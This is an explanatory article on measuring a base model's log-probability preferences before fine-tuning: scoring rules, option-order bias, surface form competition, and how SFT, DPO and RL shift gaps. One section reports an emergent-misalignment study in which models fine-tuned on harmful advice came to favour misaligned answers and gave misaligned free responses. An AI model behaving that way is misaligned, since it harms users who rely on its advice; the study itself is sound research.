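# Testing a base model's log-probability preferences before fine-tuning, and whether they predict what training can change

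## What a base model prefers before anyone trains it

A large language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude.

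A base model prefers some answers to others before any fine-tuning. Given the unfinished sentence "My favorite animal is the", it assigns some animals a higher probability than others, though no developer picked a favorite for it. It has similar preferences among political opinions, solutions to mathematics problems and ways an AI character in a story might behave. Researchers can measure these preferences from the probabilities, but it is harder to determine whether the measurements predict what later training can change.

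### Reading a leaning off a model that only continues text

Asking a base model questions is a poor way to learn about it, because it may continue the text instead of answering. The post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. The model continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Asked directly for the capital of France, a base model might not answer at all and instead list more questions about capitals.

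Testers turn the question into a sentence that the answer would complete. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a study of how a "student" model picks up preferences from a "teacher" model, did this with questions that earlier researchers had written for chatbots. The rewritten prompts include "My favorite animal is the" and "My clear preference among animals is the". Testers can then read the probability of each animal directly from the model's output, without sampling answers and counting them. The study averaged that probability over sets of 50 prompts so that no single wording decided the result.

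That works in one step because the answer is a single token. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and can be words, parts of words or characters. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these add up to 1. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text.

Most answers run to several tokens, and their probability is a product. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

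$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose answer A has two tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.2, so answer A has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the two tokens of answer B get 0.05 and 0.4, answer B has probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the model gives A five times the probability of B.

Products like these shrink fast. Fifty tokens at 0.1 each give $10^{-50}$, which a computer using ordinary single-precision numbers rounds to zero. Logarithms avoid the problem, because they turn the product into a sum:

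$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The log-probabilities of the same fifty tokens add up to about −115. This sum is the log-probability of the answer, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text.

Subtracting one log-probability from another gives the log-odds gap between two answers to the same prompt:

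$$\log P(y_A \mid x) - \log P(y_B \mid x) = \log \frac{P(y_A \mid x)}{P(y_B \mid x)}.$$

In the example, the gap is $\log 5$, or about 1.6 nats in favor of A. Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of the gap gives the odds.

| Gap in nats | Odds for the favored answer | Its share when the model gives one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
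| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

The scale is logarithmic, so a gap of 10 nats means odds 148 times as long as a gap of 5. The gap doesn't show how often the model would give either answer. Two answers can be 5 nats apart even when the likelier one is a one-in-a-million continuation, which matters a lot for training methods that depend on sampling. Summing log-probabilities over tokens also penalizes long answers, so testers use several different scoring rules, which the next section compares.

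### What each kind of training does to the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. As in pretraining, it raises the probability of the example's token at each position. Developers usually exclude the user's question from the loss, so the model learns to write responses rather than predict queries. SFT includes no bad answers to avoid. Other answers become less likely mostly because probabilities must add up to 1, and an answer that resembles the example may even become more likely. Lambert describes the main job of SFT as teaching the question-and-answer format. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples for this, and the Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million.

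Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Training widens the gap between their log-probabilities relative to the gap in a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Because only the gap matters, both answers can become less probable as long as the worse one falls further, which Lambert notes often happens in practice. Standard DPO uses pairs collected beforehand, and the model generates no answers during training. The DPO formula, covered in its own section below, determines what happens to a pair that the starting model ranks the wrong way round.

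In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the tokens of well-rated answers more probable. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a second model trained on human comparisons of answers, or a mechanical check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions. Many RL runs also add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from its starting distribution. RL can't directly reinforce an answer the model never writes, because that answer never gets a score.

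Developers usually run several of these methods in sequence, so a model entering DPO or RL has often already had SFT. Here, "starting preference" means the log-odds gap, or how often the model chooses one option, just before the training in question begins. A later section discusses whether this measure should be called a preference.

### Why anyone tests before training

The simplest reason to test a base model before fine-tuning is to have a control. When a trained model gives the target answer, training may not be the cause, because the base model may already have given that answer.

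*Connecting the Dots* (2024) designed its experiment around this worry. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI chat models, on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no training document identified it. They then asked the models what the city was, what country it was in and what people ate there. Over ten training runs, GPT-3.5 named the right city in an average of 56% of its free-form answers.

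A model that knows nothing about City 50337 might still guess Paris because it is a famous city. So the experimenters gave multiple-choice versions of the questions to the same models without the fine-tuning. They presented each question's five options in all 120 possible orders and scored the model by the probability it put on the correct letter. When the wrong options were the countries nearest to the right one, even the model without fine-tuning did well, because it tended to pick the country in the middle of the group. The experimenters then centered the options on a different country, so that a question about France listed it among the countries nearest to Belgium.

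The control, a finished chat model without the extra fine-tuning, did not work for free answers. It mostly refuses to identify an unfamiliar city, and counting refusals as failures would have made the trained model look better than it was. *Connecting the Dots* therefore asked the trained model about the wrong items and counted how often it still gave the target answer. In a companion task with 19 hidden arithmetic functions, a model that always named one of the 19 would score 1 in 19 on this baseline. A base model scored by log-probability on fixed candidates cannot refuse.

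Leaving out the base model's score as a control can reverse a conclusion. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) fine-tuned small models on sets of 100 passages about animal welfare, with or without a given feature of language, and then measured how far each model favored animal welfare. Llama-3.2-1B scored +0.656 when the passages contained emotion words and +0.485 when they didn't. Before fine-tuning, it scored about +0.77, judging by the reported proportions. Both sets of passages therefore weakened the model's original preference, and the emotional ones weakened it less. Without the starting score, the results would suggest that emotional writing makes the model more sympathetic to animals. Most of the fine-tunes on that model scored below the starting point, while most of those on the larger Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored at or slightly above it.

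Measuring the starting model badly does as much harm as not measuring it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning and found that most understated how well the models did before RL. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the starting model did when tested correctly. The forum version of their analysis adds that better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could reproduce the reported gains without training.

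Even a correct score may reflect memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found signs that the pretraining data for Qwen2.5, a model family used in many of the surprising RL results, included popular benchmark problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its starting performance, while training with random or incorrect rewards did not. These tests measured accuracy, but newly generated problems can serve as the same control when measuring log-probability gaps.

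Testing the base model first could also save money, if a cheap test can predict the result of a training run. *Mirage or Method?* examined several surprising claims about RL, including that training on one example can work as well as training on a whole dataset and that rewards need not be very accurate. The claims held for models that could already do the task before RL and failed for those that couldn't. The paper measured this ability by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

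Testing can also guide the choice of training data and method. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) examined the training tokens for tasks where base models are strong and found that 73% to 81% of them had a probability above 0.55 before fine-tuning. In standard SFT, such a token adds less than 0.6 nats to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The model therefore already predicted most of the dataset well, and much of the training signal came from the minority of tokens to which it gave low probability. It is useful to check whether those tokens are worth learning or are just noise before paying for the run.

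### Three claims that need separate evidence

*Connecting the Dots* also reports a failure. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models settled on Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. The experimenters blamed a strong bias from pretraining toward well-known cities and switched to famous ones. The episode seems to show that a starting preference matters, but people mean at least three different things by that:

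- The endpoint claim: the starting preference predicts where the model ends up after training.
- The cost claim: it predicts how much training a given change will take.
- The limit claim: it sets a boundary that no amount of training can cross.

A simple example shows how the three claims differ. Suppose two models both rank the target answer below its rival, one by 1 nat and the other by 5, and each round of training moves the gap by 3 nats toward the target. (Real training is less regular.) After one round, the first model favors the target by 2 nats and the second still favors the rival by 2. If training stopped there, the starting preference would seem to have decided the outcome. After another round, both models favor the target, so the starting gap predicted how many rounds each model needed but did not limit what training could change. The Ankara result fits all three claims because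 the experimenters changed the cities instead of training for longer.

There is good evidence, in at least one setting, that a base model's preferences persist after training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma, and found consistent differences in the human values that their scores favored. It traced these to differences in log-probability between the underlying pretrained models. New reward models trained on the two bases, with the same source and amount of data, showed the inherited differences again. The starting model is therefore a useful predictor at the amounts of training tested, but more data, or different data, might still close the difference.

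The boldest claim is that the base model limits what later training can change. A version of this claim has been known since 2023 as the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly selects a style and format. Lambert agrees that post-training largely draws out what the base model already contains. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by changing only the post-training. But he rejects the hypothesis, citing base models that learn long chains of reasoning through RL on mathematics problems and then improve on a range of other reasoning tests. He expects the "drawing out" view to hold mainly for light post-training. Training DeepSeek R1, a well-known reasoning model, took about 147,000 GPU hours of RL, compared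 with 2.8 million to pretrain its base, and developers have since devoted a growing share of their computing to post-training. If the limit moves as post-training grows, it depends on the amount of computing used and is not a fixed property of the base model.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt any universal limit on the gap that training can close. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every answer starts a finite number of nats behind its rivals. SFT can train the model directly on an unlikely answer, however large the gap. RL can reinforce that answer only after the model produces it, and an answer 10 nats behind a rival appears, on average, about once for every 22,000 appearances of that rival. A gap that SFT can close with a modest amount of training may therefore be too large for RL to close with any realistic amount of sampling.

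## How to score two candidate answers

How far an answer trails its rival before training, whether by 1 nat or 10, depends partly on how the tester asks the question and combines the token probabilities. Two common scoring rules can favor different answers from the same model. Testers comparing a model before and after training therefore have to choose the prompts, candidate answers and scoring rule in advance and use the same ones both times.

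### From a prompt to a gap

The basic test goes like this:

1. Write a prompt that a base model will naturally continue with an answer, such as an unfinished sentence or a question followed by "Answer:".
2. Write out both candidate answers exactly, including spaces and punctuation.
3. Append the first candidate to the prompt and run the model once over the whole text, without sampling.
4. Add up the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens, leaving out the prompt's.
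5. Do the same for the second candidate after the identical prompt, and subtract.
6. Repeat with paraphrases of the prompt. If the prompt lists the options, repeat with the options in the opposite order too.
7. Report the mean gap and its spread.

Spaces matter in the second step because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, therefore puts a space before each option letter in the prompt, so that it matches the letter in the answer. Without a closing mark after the answer, the score for "Yes" is the probability that the continuation begins with "Yes", which includes "Yes, but only on weekends." Adding a period or a line break to both candidates prevents this.

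The two candidates should also be the same kind of text. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, scored both candidates after the same prefix, which ended in "Final answer:". It never compared an option letter with a long written answer, because a short candidate has an advantage from its length alone.

Paraphrasing the prompt is worth the extra computing. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared hundreds of ways of scoring base models, using 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three larger ones. They judged a setup by whether its scores rose steadily during pretraining, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. They then paired setups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option won. Using only one prompt won 37% of its comparisons on the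 small models and 35% on the larger ones. Putting five solved examples before the question beat using none in 70% of comparisons on the small models.

Solved examples can bias a preference test because a base model may copy the pattern of their answers as well as their format. Gu and colleagues balance the answers in their five examples to avoid, for instance, having four that are "A". For the same reason, a test of political opinions could use examples about plain facts.

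The mean gap doesn't show how consistently the model favors one answer. Suppose five wordings of a question give gaps of 1.5, 0.9, 2.1, −0.3 and 1.8 nats. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.95. Gaps of 10, −1, −1, −1 and −1 also have a mean of 1.2, but the model favors the first answer for only one of the five wordings. *Assert, don't describe* guards against this by reporting both the mean gap and a win rate, the share of items where the target answer scores higher.

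The win rate isn't enough either. It changes only when two answers swap order, so a model can move most of the way toward an answer while its win rate stays the same. Qian and colleagues found a similar weakness in accuracy. On the small models, accuracy won only 6% of its comparisons, while the probability of the correct answer, which registers gradual change, won 93%. On the larger models, the gap narrowed to 37% against 63%.

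### Three ways to pose the choice

The candidates can be full answers, option letters or single words that complete a sentence. A question about pets could take any of these forms:

| Format | Prompt | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Question: Which animal makes the best pet? Answer: | "A dog" or "A cat" |
| Lettered options | The same question, then "A. A dog" and "B. A cat", then "Answer:" | "A" or "B" |
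| Sentence prefix | The animal that makes the best pet is the | "dog" or "cat" |

In the full-answer format, often called cloze, the model scores each answer without seeing the other. This is close to the pretraining task, and the order of the options can't matter because the prompt doesn't list them. But the format fails for answers that refer to other options, such as "none of the above".

The lettered format puts the options side by side, but it requires a model that has learned to handle multiple-choice questions. Early in pretraining, models haven't, so lettered questions give random results. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project to prepare pretraining text in many languages, scored full answers for this reason. In Qian and colleagues' comparisons, full answers did better 76% of the time on the small models, and lettered options did better 20% of the time. On the larger models the figures were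 61% and 38%, but Qian and colleagues call the change suggestive because they tested only three such models.

The better format also depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models on eight benchmarks without solved examples. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, average accuracy was 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with full answers. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, full answers did better, averaging 70.8% compared with 34.4% for letters. Adding up to ten solved examples reduced the differences but often did not remove them.

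Differences this large can distort comparisons between models or between stages of one model's training. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for Mistral-7B, a base model, and found values between 54.9% and 60.0%. Their own test, which used lettered options, gave 78.6%. At least one of the earlier scores came from full answers. If a tester used one format before training and the other afterwards, the change of format could look like an effect of training.

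A question like "Which animal makes the best pet?" has no correct answer, so a tester can't use accuracy to choose the best format for measuring preferences. But the tester can also ask factual questions in the same format. If the model gets easy ones wrong, its apparent preferences in that format are weak evidence of what it prefers.

For lettered options, the gap is easy to read. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. As Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, show, the difference between two letters' logits is exactly the log-odds between the answers they stand for:

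$$z_A - z_B = \log \frac{P(\text{A} \mid x)}{P(\text{B} \mid x)}.$$

The letter's position also affects its score. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, a problem covered in the next section. Yu and colleagues average the logits over orders in which each answer appears equally often in each position. Suppose coming first adds 2 nats to an answer's lead. A true lead of 0.5 nats then measures 2.5 in one order and −1.5 in the other, which average to 0.5. The correction is exact only if position adds the same amount to every answer.

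### A sentence that one word completes

The animal prompts in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* show how to build the third format. The listed preference prompts all end in "the", as in "The animal I admire most is the". The next word then has to be a bare singular noun, so the tester doesn't need to collect "dogs", "a dog" and "Dog" separately. "The" also fits every animal, whereas a prompt ending in "a" would disadvantage "elephant", which needs "an".

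The study started with 98 animals, kept the 46 whose names were single tokens when preceded by a space, and ranked them by their average probability over 50 prompts. A second set of 50 prompts checked whether a fine-tuned teacher had learned its preference beyond the sentences in its training data, and a third set of 50 measured how much the student had picked up. Separate sets matter for any test before and after training, because a model can memorize the wording of its training prompts.

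Even the favorite animals had low probabilities. In the 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small base models, the animals the study chose started between 0.11% and 1.24%. "Dog" was in the top two in every Pythia model the study used. A word at 1.24% has a clear lead of about 2.4 nats over one at 0.11%, although the model would usually continue the sentence with something else.

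The study picked animals near the top of the ranking so that fine-tuning would amplify a preference each model could already express. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how hard it would be to train a model to prefer an animal it rarely mentions.

It also averaged probabilities, whereas the procedure above averages log-probabilities, and the two methods can give different results. If the model assigns "dog" a probability of 10% after one prompt and 0.1% after another, the average probability is about 5%, almost all of it from the first prompt. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1%. The average probability is how often the model would write "dog" across the two prompts. Averaging log-probabilities instead gives both prompts equal influence on the gap.

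The study scored the same animals after 20 unrelated prompts, such as "Two plus two is" and "The capital of France is", to check whether training had made the model more likely to write "dog" anywhere. If it had, the model's preference among animals might not have changed.

### Three scoring rules

Few of the answers that matter for safety or politics fit into one word. With longer answers, the tester needs a rule for combining the tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the three most useful rules are the sum (the log-probability of the whole answer), the per-token mean and a corrected score:

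$$s_{\text{sum}}(y) = \log P(y \mid x)$$

$$s_{\text{mean}}(y) = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}(y)}{T}$$

$$s_{\text{corrected}}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is a prompt without the question, such as "Answer:". The corrected score, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more probable the answer becomes when the prompt includes the question.

An invented example shows how the rules can disagree. Answer A has 4 tokens and answer B has 8.

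| | Answer A | Answer B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with the question | −2.0 | −3.2 | A, by 1.2 nats |
| Per-token mean | −0.5 | −0.4 | B, by 0.1 nats per token |
| Sum, without the question | −6.0 | −9.0 | A, by 3.0 nats |
| Corrected score | +4.0 | +5.8 | B, by 1.8 nats |

The sum of the token log-probabilities shows which exact text the model is more likely to write after the prompt. A gap of 1.2 nats means the model would write A about 3.3 times as often as B. The sum is the relevant score for reinforcement learning, which depends on sampling, but it penalizes long answers.

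The per-token mean shows which answer's tokens are more predictable. B's tokens have a typical probability of 0.67, and A's have 0.61. The mean removes the penalty on length, but it can favor long answers full of stock phrases, because the rest of a phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. A gap in per-token means also doesn't give the odds between the two answers, since a lead of 0.1 per token adds up to 10 nats over 100 tokens.

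The corrected score measures how much the question raises each answer's probability. In the example, adding the question makes A about 55 times as probable and B about 330 times as probable. Without the question, A leads by 3.0 nats, perhaps because it is short or a common phrase. With the question, A leads by 1.2 nats, so the model is still more likely to write A, but the corrected score favors B by the difference, 1.8 nats.

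Different tokenizers split the same answer into different numbers of tokens, so a per-token mean can change from one model family to another even when the text doesn't. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes dividing by the answer's length in bytes instead, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *FineWeb2* could divide by tokens because all the models it compared used the same tokenizer.

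### Surface form competition

The corrected score addresses a problem described in *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). A model spreads its probability over every possible text, including many wordings of the same thing. These wordings compete for probability, so a good answer can get a low score because the model would usually phrase it differently.

Their main example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible one, but much of the probability for that idea goes to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. Another example asks for the most populous country in North America. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" gets the higher probability if the first option is written as "U.S. of A."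 instead.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the explanation by reversing the questions. In one item, the prompt is "The bar closed because" and the candidate endings are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the first a higher probability, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. They then put each candidate cause first and scored "the bar closed" as the ending. This time the 3 AM version scored higher. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 nats, with almost no change in meaning. In the reversed order, both versions scored about −12.

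Most questions can't be turned around like this, but the corrected score has the same effect in theory. By the rules of probability,

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)},$$

and $P(x)$ is the same for every candidate. Ranking answers by how much the question raises their probability is therefore the same as ranking them by how probable they make the question.

The estimate of $P(y)$ depends on the text that replaces the question. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates with no context varied wildly, so they used a short phrase from the task instead, such as "because" for the item about the bar. *Lessons from the Trenches* lists other choices, including an empty string and "Answer:". Each can give a different correction, so testers should report which one they used.

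The correction usually improved accuracy. Depending on model size, it was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the datasets. The largest GPT-3 model shows both the gains and the exceptions:

| Dataset | Sum | Per-token mean | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

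Holtzman and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to its wrong answers, which an older language model generated. Many of these answers are on topic but odd in themselves. Their low probability without the question is therefore useful evidence against them, which the correction removes.

An early use on the behavior of AI assistants came later the same year, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). They wrote roughly 200 pairs of answers to test whether models favored helpful, honest and harmless ones, and scored each answer with $\log [P(a \mid q) / P(a)]$, where $q$ is the query and $a$ the answer. They found this useful when answers differ greatly in length, and it made a significant difference to their results. They had also written paraphrases of many queries but dropped them because large models were rarely confused by the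 variations. This is some evidence that rewording a query rarely changes which answer a model prefers, but weaker evidence that the gap between the two scores is stable, since the gap can change a lot without changing the preference.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found a stronger version of the problem when they asked models whether short logical arguments were valid. When scored by raw probability, several models called every argument valid, whatever its logic or content. They used Holtzman and colleagues' correction for their main results, but on another logic puzzle, raw probability made some models more accurate. Their main finding was that models judge arguments more accurately when belief and logic agree, as when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid one has an unbelievable conclusion.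 This held under both scoring rules, except for the models that called everything valid.

There is also a direct way around competition between wordings, which is to count them all. Yu and colleagues define the model's probability for an answer as the total over every text that expresses it:

$$m(a) = \sum_{y \text{ expressing } a} P(y \mid x).$$

The tester can estimate this by sampling many continuations and sorting them by meaning. This works well for common answers and poorly for rare ones. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand will probably not appear in 100 samples, but a single run of the model gives its log-probability. Lettered options are another way to handle varied phrasing, because one letter stands for an answer however the model would have phrased it.

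### Choosing a rule before seeing the result

No scoring rule is best in every case. When Gu and colleagues compared rules on 15 base models, dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag, and the corrected score was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. In Qian and colleagues' study, the corrected score won 66% of comparisons on how well it separated small models from chance, but only 17% on larger models. On whether scores rose steadily during pretraining, it won only 18% of comparisons for the small models.

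Corrections can also move an error from one set of questions to another. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Both the corrected score and division by length helped when the correct option was shorter and hurt when it was longer. The average improved slightly or got worse.

With this many options, a tester who tries several setups can find one that supports almost any conclusion. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, each pretrained on different text, under two reasonable setups that differed in several choices. The second ranking largely reversed the first, and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other.

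The best score to use before fine-tuning depends on what the tester wants to predict. The sum is the natural choice for predicting how often the model will write a particular answer. The corrected score is better for finding out whether a question about, say, animal welfare pushes the model toward one view, because it removes the effect of how likely the wording is without the question. Reporting both takes little extra compute, since the corrected score only needs one more run per answer, without the question. If the two scores disagree, as in the invented example, the answer's lead in the sum comes from how likely its text is without the question, and the tester shouldn't describe that lead as an opinion on the question.

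### Scoring the same pairs after training

To measure what training changed, the tester runs the same prompts and answers through the trained model and subtracts the starting gap from the new one. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) give an example in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Their starting model was already a chat model, so the experiment illustrates the method but does not measure a base model's preferences.

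Each test prompt came with two fixed responses, one aligned and one misaligned. For a model $M$, the gap on pair $i$ is the difference between their per-token means:

$$S_M(i) = s_{\text{mean}}^M(\text{misaligned}_i) - s_{\text{mean}}^M(\text{aligned}_i).$$

The base-relative shift subtracts the same gap in the starting model $B$:

$$\Delta S_M(i) = S_M(i) - S_B(i).$$

A positive shift means training moved the model toward the misaligned response. DPO trains for the same kind of change, but with log-probabilities summed rather than averaged.

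Haseeb and Tahir used 50 "discovery" pairs to look for the parts of the network behind the change and 10 "validation" pairs to check their choices. They also let the models answer freely on 168 other prompts and had another AI model judge the answers.

| Training data | Mean shift, 50 discovery pairs | Mean shift, 10 validation pairs | Misaligned free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.448 | 0.290 | 26.8% |
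| Finance | 0.470 | 0.296 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 0.412 | 0.290 | 27.3% |

The direction of the change is clear, since at least 49 of the 50 discovery pairs and 9 of the 10 validation pairs shifted toward the misaligned response in every model. The size is less certain because there were only ten validation pairs, and the medical model wrote all the responses, including those the other two models scored. The shift of 0.448 is in nats per token, so it comes to about 45 nats for two responses of 100 tokens each.

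A shift also doesn't show which response the model now favors. On nine further pairs, the average gap after training was close to zero in all three models, ranging from −0.022 to +0.013 per token. Yet when the same models answered those nine prompts freely, 39% to 51% of their answers were misaligned. The gap compares only two particular texts, and a model answering freely can write many others.

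Subtracting the starting gap also cancels any fixed advantage a wording has in both models, because the text is the same before and after. This removes much of the problem that the corrected score addresses, but it doesn't remove the effect of general changes in style. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write short, blunt answers, a blunt misaligned response will gain on a polite aligned one even if the model's leaning on the issue is unchanged.

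It helps to compare the fine-tuned model with a control model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compared each student with one trained in the same way on data from a teacher without the preference, and counted only the difference between them. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth model on harmless medical advice, and it still favored the aligned responses by 0.151 per token on the validation pairs.

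A complete result includes the log-probability gap between the two answers before fine-tuning, the gap afterward, and the shift between them, because the same shift can change which answer one model favors without changing another model's preference.

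## When a higher probability is not a preference

A base model can favor one answer by a wide margin for reasons unrelated to the question. The answer may come first in the list, use a common phrase, or suit the character who seems to be speaking. The model may also be very unlikely to write either of the answers the tester scored. A simple test can detect each of these problems.

### The first option wins

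*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* scored three base models on survey questions that groups of Americans answer differently, each with two to five numbered options. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B picked the first option on every question in five of the six question sets, and on 77 of the 78 questions in the sixth. Qwen3-8B-Base's lowest rate of picking the first option was 74 out of 78. The researchers left these results out of their analysis of values because the models had not yet learned to answer with an option number.

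A tester who used only one answer order could mistake a habit of picking the first option for an opinion. Suppose 100 two-option questions all list the liberal answer first, and a model picks the first option on 95 of them. The model looks 95% liberal. If the tester reverses the order on every question and the model still picks the first option 95 times, it looks 5% liberal.

The reversal also limits how many real opinions the test could have found. An answer that wins in both orders has to win once when it is listed second. The model picks the second option only five times in each order, so at most 10 of the 100 questions can have the same winner in both orders. On the other 90 or more, the winner changed with the order.

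Averaging the two orders gives 50%, but a balanced model would also score 50%, as would a model whose real leaning is small compared with its position bias. In this invented example, coming first adds either nothing or 6 nats to an answer's lead:

| Leaning toward A | Bonus for coming first | Probability of A when first | Probability of A when second | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 nats | 50% | 50% | 50% |
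| 0 nats | 6 nats | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1 nat | 6 nats | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% |
| 1 nat | 0 nats | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Only the first row describes a neutral model. In the second and third rows, an average near 50% means the test didn't measure the model's leaning. Averaging the log-odds gaps, as in the previous section, would recover the leaning in the third row. But if coming first adds 5 nats to A and 7 to B, the gaps are 6 and −6, so they average to zero and the leaning doesn't show.

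Testers should therefore report the size of the position effect next to the leaning. If $g_1$ is the gap in favor of A when A comes first and $g_2$ is the gap when A comes second,

$$\text{leaning} = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{2}.$$

The same answer wins in both orders only when the leaning is larger than the position effect, ignoring signs.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found the same problem across 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and averaged each model's probabilities over many orders of the options. After averaging, base models of all sizes gave nearly equal probability to each option on every question. One question asks whether a person has given birth in the past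 12 months. Most people answer no, so a nearly even split suggests that the question's content had little effect on the score.

Uniform answers can also look like agreement with particular groups. Earlier work found that base models best matched the opinions of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups' answers were the closest to uniform within their categories of income, ideology and religion, so a model answering at random would also match them best.

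The models may have had leanings despite these results, because averaging probabilities can hide a leaning, as in the third row of the table. A hidden leaning is most plausible in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which had the strongest bias toward the letter "A".

A tester also can't assume that option-order bias favors the first option. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples from models built on Phi-3-mini-Instruct, a small chat model. The mean answers differed between the two orders by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models tended to favor options later in the list.

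### Common or approved

The second problem affects full answers and unfinished sentences too, and reversing the options doesn't fix it. Suppose a prompt reads "He found a wallet full of cash and" and the candidates are "kept it" and "handed it in". A higher probability for "kept it" could mean that people often keep wallets, that stories about wallets usually go that way or that the phrase is common, none of which amounts to approval.

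Kauf, Lenci and colleagues tested how well log-probabilities track what is likely to happen in the world in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024). They used about 2,000 sentences, arranged in pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", and counted how often a model gave the plausible sentence a higher probability. They ran the test on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters. Instruction tuning is SFT on requests paired with good responses.

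| Type of pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
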